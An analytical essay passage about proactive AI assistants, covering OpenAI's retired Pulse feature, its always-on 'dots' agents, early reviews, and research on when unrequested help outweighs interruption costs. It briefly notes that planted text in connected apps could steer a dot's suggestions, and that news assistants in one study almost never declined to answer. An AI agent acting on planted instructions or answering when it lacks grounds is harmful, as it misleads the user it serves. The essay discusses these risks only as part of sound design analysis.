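OpenAI meant to extend Pulse to Plus subscribers and eventually to everyone. On 1 December 2025, about ten weeks after the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" over ChatGPT. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) lists Pulse among the work OpenAI delayed, along with advertising and shopping agents. The memo is well established, since people familiar with it described it to Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The delay to Pulse is a little less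 certain, because it comes from press accounts of the memo's contents.

Pulse reached the web, but it was still only for Pro users when OpenAI announced its retirement in June 2026, about nine months after launch, and gave them 14 more days of access.

OpenAI concluded that proactive help works best when it is "personalized, action-oriented, and steerable by the user". It also reported "strong engagement" with tasks after adding them to Pulse. Pulse was already personalized, so OpenAI's main criticism seems to be that it fell short on the other two. Its cards gave people things to read, and users had limited control over what appeared on them. If the popular tasks were ones users had set themselves, their success is weak evidence that people want an assistant to choose for them.

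OpenAI gave no figures with this explanation, such as how many subscribers used Pulse, how many cards they opened or how engagement with tasks and cards compared. Pulse may have ended because its guesses were poor, but it may equally have suffered because OpenAI moved staff to other work in December and never offered Pulse to a wider audience.

### What a dot does

OpenAI returned to the idea within three months, introducing dots at its developer conference in September 2026. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer, so it can keep working when the user's laptop is closed. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that dots could access more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, work directly on the user's computer. People can message or call their dot in ChatGPT, or contact the same one in Slack and Microsoft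 Teams.

Riley also described an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. The tester's dot found the omission, prepared an invoice and waited for approval before sending it. The translator's hourly task can't do this.

In OpenAI's own demonstration, described in Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order but asks again before placing it.

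While a dot is looking for ways to help on its own initiative, it can read from connected apps but can't send or change anything, though planted text could still influence its suggestions. An action that might affect the user's accounts or share information must pass a check OpenAI calls auto-review. Users can write Custom Rules that forbid certain actions or require their approval. They can also watch the dot work and redirect it. Users must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

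Over the next two months, OpenAI gave dots more ways to start conversations and more tasks they could do. From 28 October, Pro users in the United States could text their dot, which also sends updates unprompted. In November, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things. The user first reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. A dot with access to health data can suggest another time for a workout when a meeting conflicts with it.

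At launch, dots were available to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and Enterprise customers could try a beta. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had to wait. On 2 December OpenAI began extending dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, which cut the price of getting one on a personal account from $100 to $20 a month. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots would soon have their own email addresses, so that a user could copy one into a discussion about when to meet.

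A dot can do much of what a monitoring task does. It can check flat listings against a budget, or watch an internet bill for a price rise and then look for a better deal. Its profile shows what it is monitoring and lets the user remove jobs. OpenAI's release notes from the launch of dots to the end of November don't explain how this monitoring relates to the Scheduled page, when to use each, or whether work that a dot monitors counts towards the limit of five tasks on Plus.

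### What early users thought

The most detailed early review, by Shipper (2026) in *Vibe Check*, was mixed. Shipper tested a dot for a few days before launch and came to use ChatGPT mainly through it. The dot filtered incoming emails and Slack requests and, while Shipper was rescheduling a flight, warned that the new time would clash with a meeting request Shipper hadn't read yet. But it also dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often couldn't connect to the browser inside the app. Shipper advised most people to wait a week or two.

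Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, had fewer complaints about reliability. A new dot starts with no access to the user's apps and asks for it when it needs it, and Voorhees found these requests natural and not annoying. But each user could have only one dot, with one long conversation that couldn't be searched. Voorhees suspected that OpenAI was trying to save server capacity.

Others struggled to see what dots were for. In *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, Siegler (2026) was "sort of confused" by a product that seemed split between work and play. Hoeijmakers (2026) already automated recurring jobs with AI and, in *ChatGPT Dots*, describes having trouble at first finding anything new. After a few days with a dot, Hoeijmakers began to see a difference between giving an assistant instructions and giving it a responsibility.

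TechRadar's reviewer, in *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK today*, was impressed that a dot had already spotted something the reviewer had missed. Radochia (2026), in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, preferred Meta's rival agent, Muse, at least for now. Muse is free for most uses, which makes it hard for dots to compete on simple jobs such as watching eBay listings.

These reviews describe several problems the agent caught, but the reviewers didn't count the suggestions they ignored. A warning about a clashing flight is valuable, but it justifies using the agent only if it didn't come with too many useless messages.

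### When an offer of help is worth making

Unrequested help makes sense only if people often don't ask for things they would find useful and the assistant can work out what those things are. The help must also benefit people more than the interruptions bother them, including the interruptions where the assistant guesses wrong.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, describes a way to weigh acting for the user against leaving the decision to them. Horvitz had built LookOut, which read a person's email in Outlook and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the person wanted help, or started the calendar entry.

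Horvitz gave a value to acting and to not acting, both when the user wants help and when they don't. The calculation is simpler if staying silent counts as zero. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, *b* the benefit if they do and *c* the cost if they don't. The expected gain from offering is then:

```
p × b − (1 − p) × c
```

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If welcome help saves five minutes and unwelcome help wastes one, the threshold is 1/(5 + 1), or one in six. At that rate, the five minutes saved by one welcome offer equal the five wasted by the other offers, so the assistant is worth having if more than one in six of its offers is welcome.

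How often an assistant must be right to save time overall depends heavily on how it helps. Suppose a useful card in a morning digest saves five minutes and a useless one takes ten seconds to skim. The digest breaks even if about 3 percent of its cards are useful (10/310), which at ten cards a day is one useful card every three days. If an assistant buys something without asking, and a correct purchase saves five minutes but a wrong one takes an hour to return, it has to be right 92 percent of the time to break even (60/65).

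A wrong guess does much less harm when the user has to approve the action first, because declining a proposed purchase takes seconds. This is the best argument for the way dots work. A dot can reasonably suggest dinner on fairly weak evidence, as long as it doesn't place the order.

### Do people leave useful things unasked?

The tester's invoice and Shipper's flight are clear examples. The Engadget writer who had never thought to ask ChatGPT to do something in the future is also an example, in a way. But such examples can't show how common the problem is.

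Experiments with programmers are more informative, because researchers can compare an assistant that waits to be asked with one that doesn't. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of an assistant, each used by the same 18 programmers. One only answered prompts, and the other two could also offer help based on what the programmer was doing. The programmers worked more efficiently with the proactive versions, so they were evidently missing useful help when they had to ask for it.

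The assistant also disrupted their work, though less so in the version that made its activity easier to see. Eighteen people is a small group, and programming suits this kind of help unusually well. The assistant can see the unfinished code, and a fault in it is often obvious, whereas it is harder to tell from someone's inbox that they want a trip to Arizona planned.

Pulse is a tool for things users haven't thought to request, but many of the students who tried it began to value it after making requests.

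### Can an assistant work out what they are?

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to decide from a record of someone's computer activity whether to offer help, and what to offer. In the test, it offered help on every occasion when help was welcome, but only about half of all its offers were welcome. The researchers used another model, trained on people's choices, to judge the offers, so the figure is an estimate of what users would accept.

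A rate of one half is well above one in six and far above what a morning card needs, but it is far too low for an assistant that acts without approval.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test that is closer to what a dot does. A model had to search a simulated worker's documents, emails and calendar for a problem nobody had mentioned, identify it correctly and choose the right way to resolve it. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed all three steps 40 percent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, came out about a year after GPT-5 and would probably do better.

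Real life is harder than the test in one respect, because the test always contained a problem to find. On many days nothing in an inbox needs attention, and the agent should say nothing. An agent that looks for ways to help may make a suggestion anyway, much as the news assistants in the EBU and BBC study almost never declined to answer. The share of useful offers would then fall on quiet days, even if the model were excellent at recognising real problems.

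### What an interruption costs

One minute is probably too low for a message that arrives while someone is concentrating. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) recorded how 27 people used their computers over two weeks. When an alert drew them away from a task, they spent nearly ten minutes on the interruption and another ten to fifteen before returning to focused work on it.

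Not all of that time was lost, because some of it went to things they would have had to do anyway. But an interruption takes time even when the message is welcome. If it does take ten minutes, a message that saves only five is never worth sending. The threshold stays at one in six only if the help saves an hour, which leaves 50 minutes after the interruption (10/(50 + 10)). A warning about a missed flight might save that much time, but a restaurant tip doesn't.

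Time is also an incomplete measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer emails with and without interruptions. The task took a little over 20 minutes with interruptions and nearly 23 without, and the interrupted work was no worse. But the interruptions also led to more stress and frustration. If an assistant were judged only by how quickly its users finished, these results would favor interrupting them more often.

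Experiments with phone notifications support the same conclusion. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016), in "Silence Your Phones", asked 221 people to spend one week with alerts on and their phones close by, and another with alerts off and their phones out of reach. Participants reported more inattention and restlessness in the week with alerts on.

Receiving notifications in batches may be better than turning them all off. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) tested several ways of delivering notifications on 237 people over two weeks. People whose notifications arrived in three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and in a better mood than those who received them as usual. People who got none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. Both phone studies relied on self-reports and covered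 all kinds of notifications, most of them less useful than a good assistant's would be.

The result for batches favours the least ambitious design, which is to deliver everything once a day. Pulse did this, and a daily suggestions task does it at an hour the user picks. A dot that texts whenever it finds something loses the benefit of batching, but it can deliver news that can't wait until morning, such as the clash with Shipper's flight.

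Timing within the day matters too. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional programmers for five days and examined 229 unrequested suggestions. The programmers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work, and dismissed 62 percent of those that came in the middle of a task. They took 45 seconds to make sense of well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for ones they had asked for.

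Engaging with a suggestion doesn't prove that it helped, but these rates suggest that an assistant with good timing can exceed a threshold of one in six. A programming tool can detect when someone has finished a piece of work. A dot connected to a calendar can detect when a meeting ends, but it may be unable to tell whether the user is writing a difficult letter or waiting for a bus.

### People who don't know what to ask for

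The strongest objection to scheduled tasks is that they help those who need help least. To set one up, a person has to recognise a job worth repeating, know that ChatGPT can do it and describe it well enough. Someone who has never heard of a price-match request, for example, won't schedule a search for one. Even TechRadar conceded in its enthusiastic June review that scheduled tasks need the user's input to begin with.

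Users can get some ideas for tasks from the examples on the Scheduled page, which include a daily brief and email monitoring, or from a friend who shares a task that works. The daily suggestions prompt helps more, because one vague request covers many things the user would never have listed, but the user still has to know that the prompt exists.

Unrequested help has a similar weakness. Pulse drew on past chats and memory, so it was most useful to people who had already told ChatGPT a lot. Before a dot can find a forgotten invoice, its owner has to create the dot, connect an inbox and, at present, pay at least $20 a month. People who don't know what to ask ChatGPT for are unlikely to be the first to do all this.

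An assistant that chooses its own work is also as hard to check as a silent monitoring task. If Shipper's dot had missed the clash, Shipper would have had no reason to suspect a problem until the meeting.

Another reason to leave the final choice with the user is that a company that uses engagement to decide when to send messages will tend to send too many. Horvitz's calculation weighs the benefits and drawbacks for the person who receives the help. OpenAI can count how often people open a message, but that count includes people who open a card and find nothing useful in it.

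OpenAI could have ChatGPT propose scheduled tasks and let the user decide whether to accept them. For example, after the translator had billed the same client late twice, ChatGPT could offer to check for unbilled work every Friday. Rejecting a bad proposal would take the translator a few seconds, once. If the translator accepted, the proposal would become an ordinary task on the Scheduled page, with an instruction the translator could read, change or delete.
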